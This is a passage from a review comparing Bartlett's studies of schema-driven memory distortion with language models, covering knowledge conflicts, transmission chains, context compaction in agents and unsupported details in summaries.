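| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

When given only the text, four of the five models followed it in 94% to 100% of cases, even on famous subjects. The fifth, Llama, followed it only 72% of the time on the most popular third of the subjects. When the models had already given an answer, popularity mattered for most of them. Claude switched to the false answer for 95% of the least popular subjects and 72% of the most popular, and Llama for 85% and 54%. Popular subjects usually appear more often in a model's training data, so this pattern is expected if a stronger prior produces more errors.

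However, the model's earlier answer was also in the context window, so it had to choose between two pieces of text as well as between the text and its training. The earlier answer was present for both obscure and famous subjects, so the difference in results between them still points to the training. DeepSeek's 53% also makes it seem to have kept its earlier answer more often than it did, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

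Some of these refusals may also not be errors. In one of the false sentences, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. In another, a man who died in 1954 directed *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008. Nobody had told the models whether the question was about the text or about the world, and a sensible reader would reject both claims. Bartlett had asked his readers to reproduce the story, so only the condition with an instruction to use the text is comparable, and the reversions disappeared in that condition.

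Earlier studies had produced very different figures. Jeripity Venkata reports that when Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in a real passage, models kept to what they had learned about 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent new passages around the false answer, models followed them in about 96% of cases. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the rest of Longpre's passages, which still fitted the original name. This would matter for ordinary documents, in which an odd detail usually sits among normal ones. For example, minutes that give March as the start of a timetable otherwise read just like minutes that give September. But the explanation comes from comparing studies that also used different models, and a model from 2021 is unlikely to read as well as a current one.

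In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) show how much a test's results can depend on its smaller details. They gave 31 open models, each with at most 32 billion weights, prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" On average, the models gave the answer they had learned in training 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company headquarters. Larger models tended to give the learned answer more often. Replacing the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the text more often, typically by 19 percentage points.

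The wording of the question had an even larger effect. In one model, replacing a question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of learned answers by 95 percentage points. With swings this large, it makes little sense to classify models by whether they rely on memory or on the text.

Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the models for the same facts without any false statement. Several of the smaller models could not name the author of a single book in the set. They had followed the false text about authors closely, but they had no knowledge that conflicted with it. A low rate of reversion is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how the model would have answered without the text.

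### Telling a model to use only the text

Bergman and Roediger found that strict instructions reduced people's distortions soon after reading but not a week later. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that such an instruction works almost perfectly for models. But the models were tested on only one short sentence, which gave the answer in nearly the same words as the question.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) set a harder test using whole passages. They first established how each of six models already answered a question, then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an absurd one. If a model's answer was that asteroid debris had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a witch's dance party. The models had to choose among four options based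 on the passage alone.

All six models did worse when the passage contradicted them. Qwen2.5-14B chose the passage's answer 87% of the time when it agreed with the passage, 70% when the contradiction was plausible and 42% when it was absurd. Mistral-7B did so 65%, 29% and 38% of the time. GPT-5.2, by far the strongest of the six, still scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with it.

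The same models had little trouble when they only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question. Qwen2.5-14B scored 78 out of 100 on passages that agreed with its prior knowledge, 80 on plausible contradictions and 81 on absurd ones. It could evidently find and reproduce the statement, so missing information does not explain why it did worse when it had to choose an answer. This is quite good evidence that prior knowledge can interfere with a model's use of a text even when the model has the full text.

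This does not show that the models reverted to their beliefs. Three of the four options were wrong and only one of those three matched what the model believed, so a model could answer wrongly without choosing it. A model may also avoid an option about a witch's dance party because it looks like a joke, regardless of what the model believes about Phobos.

Sun and colleagues then varied how strict the instruction was, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", in two small models. On plausible contradictions, Mistral-7B chose the passage's answer 58% of the time with the weak wording and 54% with the strict wording. On absurd ones, the figures were 53% and 54%. For OLMo2-7B, the strict wording lowered the average score over all tasks from 45% to 31%. Stricter wording therefore doesn't seem to help, at least in models of this size. This conclusion is tentative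 because Mistral-7B did better in this experiment on contradicting passages than on agreeing ones, the reverse of the main result.

Sun and colleagues found that models followed a plausible passage more often when it was repeated several times. Repetition helped more than insisting on the passage, and about as much as adding an explanation of why its answer was right, which raised Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 70% to 86%. Extra copies let attention draw the same statement from more places, which is roughly the effect of a stronger memory trace, but they may also signal that the statement is important.

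Passages also interfered with answers from a model's own beliefs. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its beliefs, GPT-5.2 was right 89% of the time if the passage agreed with them and 34% if it plausibly contradicted them. GPT-5.5 was much better at ignoring the single false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test, but he had also warned it that the text might contain errors.

None of these experiments covers the case of the unrecorded vote, because the text always contains the answers to their questions. The instruction "use only the text" might help more or less when the text doesn't contain the answer.

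### Stories from other cultures

Bartlett's English readers made a Kathlamet story more English when they retold it. Language models are trained on far more English and American stories than Kathlamet ones, so one might expect them to do the same. However, most research on this has models write stories rather than retell them.

Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, describes two large studies of this type. Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which somebody settles a small conflict in a community by reconnecting with tradition. Bhagat and colleagues asked 108 people from 71 regions of India to check 540 generated stories about Indian cultures, and 88% of the stories misrepresented something. Yet models correctly answered about 77% of direct questions in English about the same cultural facts, so they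 apparently contained a good deal of information that they did not use in the stories.

Rathore's own study is much smaller. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 stories in the style of the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales, and a program compared them with 42 authentic passages in English translation. On average, each model's stories were closer to the requested tradition than to the other two, but they also resembled each other across traditions, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rathore takes this as partial homogenisation. That interpretation is hard to judge without the same figure for the authentic passages, because any three short Indian tales in modern English will have something in common.

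Stories that the models wrote in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali scored lower still, by 0.11 to 0.27. Rathore acknowledges that this may be because the program compared them with English texts.

In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) gave four open models proverbs to turn into stories. They collected about 13,000 stories based on 414 proverbs in 15 languages, and compared stories from an original proverb with stories from its translation. The lesson mostly stayed the same, but the characters and their roles often changed. Different models also produced similar stories. The examples of changed roles are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers selected stories that combined a similar meaning with a large change in the characters. A proverb also has no plot, so the model must invent one, and nothing it invents can count as an intrusion.

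Pranida and colleagues (2025), whose work Alshaalan and colleagues summarise, came closer to Bartlett's method. They gave models Javanese and Sundanese stories with local names, foods and customs, and the models still produced endings that did not suit the culture. The models were working from unfamiliar stories, as Bartlett's participants were, but they had to continue the stories rather than recall them, so new material was expected.

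These studies are therefore evidence about a model's prior, and suggest which way its retellings would drift if they drifted at all. A real counterpart to Bartlett's experiment would give a model an unfamiliar story, ask for a retelling and count what the model added. Spens and Burgess did this with "The War of the Ghosts", but their model received the story through a compressed memory or further training rather than in its context window.

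### A story the model has already read

"The War of the Ghosts" is a poor choice for testing a current model, because a model that retells it accurately may be reciting it from its training data. Bartlett printed the story in 1932, and it has since appeared in textbooks, articles and lecture notes that are likely to be in any large training set.

The opposite result would be just as ambiguous. The same textbooks describe how Bartlett's readers turned canoes into boats and seal hunting into fishing. A model that makes these changes may be repeating accounts of the experiment from its training data, in which case its resemblance to human readers would be misleading. Changing the names in the story would not help much, because the plot is easy to recognise.

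The published word lists have the same weakness. A model may well have read that "sleep" is the word missing from the list with "bed" and "dream", and may reject it for that reason. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with pairs by generating new codes for every run. A test with stories or minutes would also need new texts.

### A test that would isolate schematic intrusions

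Suppose that researchers write minutes for 200 school boards that do not exist. All the results in this example are invented.

1. They write each set of minutes in two versions. The new timetable starts in March in the atypical version and in September in the typical one. Everything else is the same, including the date of the next meeting, which is in May.
2. They ask the model 100 times, without any minutes, when a school board's new timetable would start. It answers September 70 times, January 20 times and other months 10 times.
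3. They ask for a summary of each version in a separate conversation, and tell the model that it may leave out anything it is unsure of.
4. People who do not know the model's guesses compare each summary with the minutes.

People should score the summaries because a model's prior expectations can affect its grades. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, used as a grader, marked down an answer that correctly reported a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o was instructed to compare the answer with the reference, but it criticised the medical advice.

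The invented results are as follows:

| Month in the summary | Atypical version (March) | Typical version (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 168 | 188 |
| Left out | 12 | 8 |
| September, wrongly | 14 | – |
| May, from the next meeting | 3 | 2 |
| Another wrong month | 3 | 2 |

The most important figure is

share of errors on the guess = 14 / (14 + 3 + 3) = 70%

If the 20 errors had been spread evenly over the 11 wrong months, only about two would have been September. The actual share was 70%, which matches how often the model guessed September without the minutes. The three summaries that gave May look like misreadings. The typical version cannot reveal a schematic error because the model's guess is correct there. However, only four of its summaries gave the wrong month, which shows that the model rarely gets the date wrong for other reasons.

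The dates test how a model handles contradictions, and the vote is varied separately. Some minutes record that the board voted, some don't mention how it decided, and the rest state that it decided without a vote. If the model writes "voted" for 50 of 200 minutes that don't mention how the board decided, but for only 4 of 200 that state there was no vote, its prior adds missing details much more often than it overrides stated ones. The usual tests of knowledge conflict would miss nearly all of these 54 errors.

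Two further changes would test the two claims in Bartlett's account separately. The researchers could change the prior by training a copy of the model on documents from Australia, where the school year begins around the end of January. Given the same minutes, the copy's errors should then move from September to January. The researchers could weaken the trace by giving the original model a short summary of the minutes instead of the full text. If its September errors rose from 14 to 45 while its guesses stayed the same, the weaker trace would explain the increase, but not the 14 errors the model made with the full minutes in its context window.

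## What repeated retelling and repeated summarising do to a text

In Bartlett's method of serial reproduction, each reader saw only the previous reader's version of the story. If one reader left out the seals, the next could put them back only by guessing. The closest matches for a language model are when it receives only another model's retelling, or when software has replaced a long conversation with a summary, because in both cases the model cannot see the original text.

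Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, describe one step of such a chain as

next version ~ P(· | current version)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from", and P stands for the model together with its instructions and settings. Nothing earlier than the current version enters the formula, so a chain cannot recover what it has lost. Suppose that two different originals have each produced a range of possible versions, with probabilities X and Y. After one more retelling,

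D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If one story has the young men hunting seals and another has them fishing, and a model retells both as "they went out on the river", no later version can depend on which story it was. A later model may write that they were fishing, but it would be just as likely to do so for either story.

Within a single step, however, a model usually has the whole previous version in its context window, while Bartlett's readers wrote from memory.

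### Which parts of a story survive

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT stories that psychologists had already used in transmission chains with people. They asked it to shorten each story, then to shorten its own version, for a total of three steps. They ran five chains for each of five experiments and recorded which details remained. The table shows the results of four of the experiments.

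| Content that survived better | Compared with | Difference in share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Social information, such as an affair | Other information, such as the weather | 32 points |
| Warnings of danger in a product report | Other statements about the product | 52 points |

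Most of this change is selective omission. In the story about stereotypes, a wife cooks for her husband's boss and also goes out for drinks with friends. A summary that keeps the cooking and drops the drinks is more stereotypical than the original, even though it adds nothing. The clearest additions came from ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, who might be helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted such details negatively, as people had.

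The drift probably wasn't toward what is typical. Most running shoes don't sprain ankles, yet a warning that a certain shoe could do so was the type of statement that survived best. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that people like to pass on threats, gossip and bad news, so the training data contains many examples of them. The model would then have a prior about what people write, which is closer to a habit of style than to a schema of how things usually go.

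Repeating the retelling also had little effect. ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first step, whereas people in Kashima's experiment favoured them only toward the end of the chain. Most of the experiments used a single story, and ChatGPT's outputs varied little from chain to chain, so the results are better evidence about these particular texts than about stories in general.

The request had explicitly allowed omissions, which explains why details disappeared, but not why those particular ones did. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which reruns a telephone game with 15 copies of GPT-3.5, warns that telling models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" may instead artificially inflate how much of it survives. Gauld and Stephenson's doubts about instructions therefore apply to chains of models too.

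### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran much longer chains. They took 450 English texts of 100 to 200 words from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translated each text into another language and back 100 times. One news item went through Thai as follows:

| Round | Content of the English version |
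|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine after slabs fall off his vehicle and write off a passing car worth £50,000. |
| 2 | A stone slab falls off the lorry and damages a car worth up to £50,000. |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a large rock comes off it and makes cars swerve. |
| 50 | A bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hits it and causes an explosion. |
| 100 | A small car receives $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hits it and causes an explosion. |

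Mohamed and colleagues had another model split each version into single statements and check them against the original. The score is the share of statements that the original supports. A version that left out most of the original could still score perfectly, so a falling score indicates unsupported details rather than omissions.

The scores fell slowly when the texts went through French, German or Dutch, and fastest with Thai. When the two models took turns and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the score was 0.054 after ten rounds, which means the original supported almost nothing in the text by then. After a hundred rounds it was 0.04.

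Mohamed and colleagues did not measure the direction of the errors, and those in the lorry example follow no single pattern. "Car" is a more common word than "lorry", which fits a drift toward the familiar. The £50,000 moved from the value of the car to the fine, which is a misreading. The change from a fine to compensation looks like rationalisation, because compensation makes more sense for a bus hit by a rock. Other changes made the story stranger, because a bus is less likely than a driver to receive a fine, and a falling rock is unlikely to cause an explosion.

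Lower temperatures and stricter instructions both reduced the distortion. With Llama and French, the score fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same at a temperature of almost zero, but kept falling at a temperature of 1. Random sampling therefore seems to have caused much of the drift, at least in this easy language pair. But a low temperature can also preserve a mistake, because a nearly deterministic chain keeps repeating any version that translates back into itself, even an inaccurate one.

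The models also lost accuracy steadily without translation, when they had to rephrase news articles in English and preserve their full meaning. The decline had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. All of these models had between seven and nine billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less at each step.

### Do the chains settle anywhere?

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) takes the term "attractor" from research on cultural change. An attractor is a form toward which retellings converge from many different starting points. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* describes chains of people that began with very different mathematical functions and all ended with straight lines, most of them rising. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found a possible attractor in a chain of 50 model retellings, where the story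 stayed within a narrow range of meanings from the 14th version to the 41st. The paper presents this result, from a single chain, as preliminary.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found a more regular pattern when they had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row: the wording can start to alternate between versions. One sentence described the filibuster, a tactic for delaying votes in the US Senate, as preventing 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, GPT-4o-mini had changed this phrase to "dominating the minority". It became "overpowering the minority" in the eighth round and returned to "dominating" in the ninth.

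To measure such cycles, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds before it:

periodicity = 1 − average difference in wording between versions two rounds apart

A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. In English, GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. For comparison, a single paraphrase in one of their tests differed from its input by 0.68, which corresponds to a score of 0.32.

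The cycle probably has little to do with schemas. A paraphrase must differ from its input, and the wording from one round earlier is an easy alternative. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier wording and required the paraphrase to differ from both, the cycle grew from two steps to three.

The drift before the cycle is more relevant. The sentences became steadily more predictable, and not only to the model that had written them. When several models took turns, Llama 3 8B still predicted the later paraphrases more easily, so the models seem to share some tendencies. The sentences largely kept their meaning, so the drift was mainly toward favoured wording. In the example, though, the 51 senators also became "a simple majority of 51 senators". The original sentence does not mention a majority. The detail is correct, but supplying it takes knowledge of the Senate.

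Geng and colleagues found that whether a chain of rephrasings settles depends largely on how the model selects each token. They had four models rephrase the first sentences of 450 texts 50 times in a row. When the models always took the most probable token, the chains soon repeated themselves. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a story that commences with a prologue and a narrative that begins with one.

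When the models sampled their tokens instead, many chains kept producing new sentences. In a longer test with GPT-4o-mini, the average chain contained 24 to 31 different sentences after 50 rounds, depending on the type of text, and 104 to 163 after 500. Between 66% and 76% of the chains produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds. But a sentence counted as new even if it differed only by a comma, so these figures do not show that the meaning kept drifting.

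Neither study therefore shows chains converging to the prior in Griffiths and Kalish's sense, where the outcome no longer depends on the starting text. When a model alternates forever between "begin" and "start", its output still depends on the prologue it was given. The instruction to preserve the meaning ties each version closely to the previous one, and in the theory a strong enough tie can make convergence extremely slow. To show a drift toward the familiar, researchers would also have to measure the models' prior expectations without giving them a text, which none of these chain experiments did.

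### Compaction in working agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a long task by itself, for instance by searching the web or editing and running code. The results fill its context window, so the software has to compact them into a summary regularly. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Slipstream* that Anthropic recommends doing this after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work. A long task can therefore involve many rounds of compaction, in which each summary draws on the one before it.

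In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested what happens to unusual instructions by placing 20 project constraints in a simulated conversation of 88 turns and mentioning each only once. For example, the program had to retry failed operations up to 7 times instead of the usual 3, and the client had forbidden Redis, a popular tool for storing temporary data. A model then summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised the summary.

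| Condition | Total compression | Correct | Partly correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | none | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One compaction | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Two compactions | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| Three compactions | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

Zahn and Chana conclude that the model reverts to reasonable defaults, such as 3 retries, without any sign of doubt. If so, this is the drift toward the prior that Bartlett's account predicts. But their results only classify constraints as correct, partly correct or lost. They do not count how many of the lost constraints the model replaced with the default, replaced with something else, or stopped mentioning. They argue that because every constraint was unusual by design, losing one must lead to the usual choice. This is plausible for the retry limit, but it is an inference from the design of the test.

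In another of their tests, by contrast, Claude did not invent details. It compressed 2,000 facts about invented drug compounds into a summary of about 3,000 characters and then answered 20 questions about them. It answered 40% correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 60%, so a model does not always fill the gaps in its notes. However, guessing may have been harder in this test, because nobody has a default expectation about how strongly an imaginary compound binds to its target, while almost any programmer could guess a retry limit. A direct question also makes it easy to admit ignorance.

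The 40% figure is hard to believe. The facts averaged about 55 characters each, so the summary had room for only about 54 of the 2,000 in their original wording, or less than 3%. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nothing correctly once the compressed text was a fifth of the original length or shorter. Zahn and Chana also have a reason to stress compaction's failures, because they propose a rival system that stores each fact as a separate database entry. They report that their system kept every constraint in their test.

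The losses in the constraint test are still large but unsurprising, because compressing the original 23,000 characters 31-fold would leave about 740, or 37 per constraint if the summary contained nothing else. Each round also increased the total compression, so the table does not show how much of the loss came from repeated summarising and how much from having less room. Comparing the result with a single summary of the same final length would have separated the two effects.

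### Does the error grow faster than the number of compactions?

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that it does, provided that the agent cannot recover what a summary drops. This does not follow merely from losing information repeatedly. If every compaction loses 10% of the facts that remain, the total loss is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

after n compactions, which gives 10%, 19% and 27%. The loss grows more slowly than the number of compactions, because there is less left to lose each time. For the prediction to hold, later compactions must do more damage than earlier ones. They might, since new work competes with old facts for space in the summary.

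In the paper's own test, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document with 12 facts spread through it. It read the document in pieces and regularly replaced its notes with a summary, a step called compaction. At the end it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when compaction was most frequent. A version that kept the original pieces and searched them for each question recalled about 95%, however often compaction took place. This is good evidence that losing the original matters, but it does not establish a curve that bends upward.

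Zahn and Chana's figures only partly fit the prediction. The share of constraints that were not fully correct rose from 9% after the first compaction to 38% after the second, much more than double, and to 54% after the third. The second compaction therefore caused the largest increase. The increases can't keep growing in any case, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

### What the summaries get wrong

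Chen and colleagues examined failures caused by compaction in agents that wrote code or searched the web. In roughly 90% of them, the summary had left out something the agent later needed. In one search for a person, the summary dropped the correct candidate from a list of three, and the agent never returned to him and gave the wrong answer. In the remaining failures, the summary added something false or changed a detail incorrectly, and sometimes also left something out.

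One of these false changes closely resembles a schematic intrusion. The agent had established that a sideshow performer 18 inches tall was Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead. Chen and colleagues call the replacement fabricated. Hudson was a real seventeenth-century court dwarf, famous for being about that height, so the name may well have come from the model's general knowledge. The model made this error while the original text was still in its context window. The error could also have been a misreading, if Hudson had appeared in the earlier search results.

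In another case, the agent had to remove a function from one file but leave it in a second. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, which is a simpler and probably more common request. The agent followed the summary and broke the program.

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 147 tasks in simulated phone and computer applications. The agent succeeded less often as the space for its history shrank, even though it could recover most facts that a summary had dropped by querying the applications again. Missing facts therefore do not explain all of the decline. At moderate limits, deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarising it or slightly better. Summaries clearly helped only at the tightest limit, where the success rate was 73%, compared with 42% for deletion.

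The agents seemed to lose track of where they were in the task. At the last decision before finishing, agents chose to stop in 67% of trials when they had the full history, 77% when they had only the most recent text, and 45% when they had a very short summary. After a compaction, agents also made more failed attempts and repeated more of their earlier steps.

Min and colleagues call lost facts an "incomplete" explanation, so lost facts could still be the main cause. Their experiments do not fully separate missing information from distorted information or from poor use of the summary. They do show that an agent can go wrong after compaction without inventing anything, for example by repeating a step it has already taken. That is a memory error, but it does not replace a detail with a more typical one.

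### An omission followed by a guess

Suppose that the client asked for 7 retries and the finished program makes 3. Someone who compares only the request and the program will see what looks like a schematic intrusion, because an unusual number has become the usual one. But the summary in between could have contained any of the following:

- **"Retry 7 times."** The summary was right, and the agent ignored or misread it.
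- **Nothing about retries.** The summary left out the limit. The agent later needed a number to write the program and chose a common one.
- **"Retry 3 times."** The summary contained the intrusion, and the agent followed it.

When the summary doesn't mention retries, the error happens in two steps. First, the summary drops the client's limit, which may happen because space is short or because the limit came up only once. General knowledge need not play any part in this step, but it then supplies the 3. The agent may not be misremembering, since a new programmer who had never heard of the client's request would also write 3. The number becomes a confabulation only if the agent presents it as something the client asked for.

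The results on compaction support the comparison with Bartlett less strongly if the summaries only omitted constraints and the agent filled in the defaults afterwards. Zahn and Chana counted 53% of constraints as lost after three rounds. If the agent then chose the default for four out of five of these, about 42% of all constraints would end up at their defaults. The final result would show a strong drift toward the prior, even if no summary had ever contained a default.

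The two steps fit the common reading of Bartlett, in which schemas fill gaps in memory. Compaction may be the clearest example of this in language models, because the gap is visible in the summary. But compaction does little to explain why a model adds a vote to minutes that it has in full, since no text is missing.

In a chain of retellings, one version may drop a detail and the next may supply a typical one. Comparing only the first text with the last would then show a replacement that no single retelling made. To detect this, researchers would have to compare each version with the one before it. In Bartlett's own chain, by contrast, each reader still had something to reinterpret as the black thing gradually became a soul.

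Du suspects that repeated summaries produce a "sanitized, generic version of history", but supports this with an imagined case of an agent forgetting an instruction never to call a company's main database directly. Zahn and Chana used only unusual constraints, so their results can't test this. A better test of compaction would include ordinary constraints too, and compare the summaries themselves to see whether they omit unusual constraints more often than ordinary ones. The agent's choices wouldn't reveal every omission. If the client had asked for 3 retries and the summary left this out, the agent would probably still choose 3.

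### What changes if the original remains available

If every model in a chain could read the original as well as the latest version, errors would not have to build up from step to step. A model could still make a mistake, but the next could correct it. Colaco and Lahjouji's archive had this effect on recall, since a fact missing from one summary remained in the stored text.

Keeping the original also makes it possible to check a summary before relying on it. In Chen and colleagues' system, the agent continues to work from the full text while another process writes the summary. A model then compares the summary with what the agent did next, and repairs it if it lacks something the agent used. This raised success rates by up to 8.8 percentage points. It works because most errors show up quickly. In web searches, 97% first appeared in the agent's next step, and in programming tasks 88% appeared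 within three steps. The check would miss a constraint that only matters much later.

Du recommends storing the raw records outside the context window, where an agent can search them. This should help most when the agent knows that something is missing. It can look up the retry limit if its instructions require it to check every number against the records, or if the summary mentions that the client set one. If the summary gives the limit as "3" without qualification, the agent has little reason to search. An agent that has never read about the ban on Redis is also unlikely to look for it.

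## Unsupported details in summaries of real documents

In everyday use, a model can usually read the whole document it is summarising, so its errors in this setting are the hardest to explain by a fading memory trace. Researchers find these errors by having people compare each summary with its source.

These errors are usually sorted into two types, intrinsic and extrinsic. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper from the company Augnito on medical notes, credits the terms to Maynez and colleagues, who in 2020 called errors that contradict the source intrinsic and errors that add to it extrinsic. Alansari and Luqman still use them in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025). A wrong starting date for the school board's timetable would be intrinsic and the unrecorded vote would be extrinsic, but neither term implies a cause.

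### How often people find errors

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had nine writers judge summaries of their own unpublished short stories, 25 in all. The stories could not have been in any model's training data, and the writers knew them better than other judges would. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) hired two linguists who work as fact-checkers to mark errors in summaries of everyday conversations. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether summaries stated broader conclusions than the original papers.

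In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a single annotator scored 51 outputs about clinical trials on six aspects, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims scored worst, averaging 1.55. If the annotator gave only whole numbers, at least 23 outputs scored 1 on this aspect. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, people checked notes a model had written from 100 doctor-patient conversations.

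| Material | Models | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 70B | Less than full marks for accuracy from the story's author | 56%, 70% and 92% of summaries |
| Everyday conversations | GPT-4 | A passage that conflicts with the conversation or lacks evidence in it | about 23% of summaries |
| Medical abstracts | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 70B | A broad conclusion where the abstract had none | 48%, 26%, 22%, 29% and 71% of summaries |
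| Clinical trials | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The lowest score for unsupported claims | at least 45% of outputs |
| Medical notes | an unnamed model | A claim that human annotators rejected | 10.4% of claims |

These figures are hard to compare. The writers could deduct a mark for details that were merely unclear, and the stories were difficult. The figure for medical notes looks low partly because it counts individual claims rather than whole notes. If each claim independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, 88% of notes with 20 claims would contain at least one error. Most of these models are at least a generation old, and current ones may do better.

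Figures for news vary just as much. Ferracane and colleagues cite an error rate below 5% for GPT-3's news summaries in 2023. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a later comparison in which the share of misrepresentations was 15% for GPT models, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Copilot and 34% for Gemini. The newer systems are unlikely to summarise less accurately than GPT-3, so the two tests probably counted different things.

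Language models would be cheaper judges than people, but they miss many errors. Claude gave full marks for accuracy to 85% of the short-story summaries, while the writers did so for only 27%. An automatic method developed for summaries of books scored all three models at about 0.99 out of 1. On sentences from simpler summaries, the best judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B, disagreed with a human annotator 10% to 14% of the time, which is about as often as the annotators of the medical notes found an error.

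### Sorting the errors by cause

The same studies contain examples of at least five ways in which a summary can go wrong:

| In the document | In the summary | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A patient smoked for about fifteen years. | He has a "15 pack-year history", which implies a pack a day. | The model supplied a typical detail. |
| Greg and Betsy argue about who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten. | Johnny is "their son". | The model stated an inference as a fact. |
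| A long story has several characters. | Two of them become one person. | The model merged separate passages. |
| A diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in certain young patients. | The drug is an effective and safe treatment option. | The model dropped qualifications. |
| The cold settles into the narrator on a summit, which implies that he dies. | He decides to stay there. | The model misread the passage. |

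Merging occurred mainly in Llama's summaries. The longer stories did not fit into its context window, so it summarised them in pieces and then summarised the summaries. Llama made 15 of the 18 errors about who a character was, which Subbiah and colleagues attribute to this procedure. A model can also confuse people in a short text. In one of the conversations, one speaker asked the other to call or send an email, and the summary reversed who would contact whom.

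Qualifications are easy to lose because they are often only a few words long. *When Less is More* gives the example "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin." A compressed version can remain fluent and on topic without identifying Thorin as the exception.

### How many errors are typical details?

Ferracane and colleagues come closest to counting such details. They classify about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, a smaller model, as "circumstantial inference", meaning details that the conversation suggests but does not establish. "Their son" is one example. In another, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, Cameron answers "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter.

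The 38% includes details inferred from evidence as well as details supplied by expectation, so it is not a count of schematic intrusions. Johnny's case rests largely on evidence in the conversation, since two people who share kindergarten duties are probably his parents. Peyton's rests more on expectation, because people also call their partners "honey". A single linguist assigned the errors to this category. The category also excludes facts about the world, such as the first name a model added when a speaker had said only "Biden". Such additions clearly come from the model's prior, though they are usually true.

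Ferracane and colleagues made the same count for BART, an older and much smaller model trained specifically to summarise. Only 1% of its errors were circumstantial inferences. More than half were logical errors, such as wrong verbs and misplaced negations, compared with 17% for the newer models. If poor use of the text were enough to produce schematic additions, BART should have made many. It probably had a weaker prior about families. The newer models' summaries were also often longer and less literal, which gave them more room to add things.

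The writers who judged the short stories marked 104 errors of fact: 39 about actions, 23 about feelings, 18 about characters, 15 about causes and 9 about settings. These categories describe what each error was about but not where it came from. Subbiah and colleagues say that some errors came from models being "overly normative", but they don't count them. In one story the narrator thinks that a man called Arkady looks nice and feels warm in the cheeks. Claude missed the attraction and gave the scene a conventional heterosexual reading. The text contained clues to an unfamiliar situation, and the summary replaced it with a familiar one, much as Bartlett's readers did with the ghosts.

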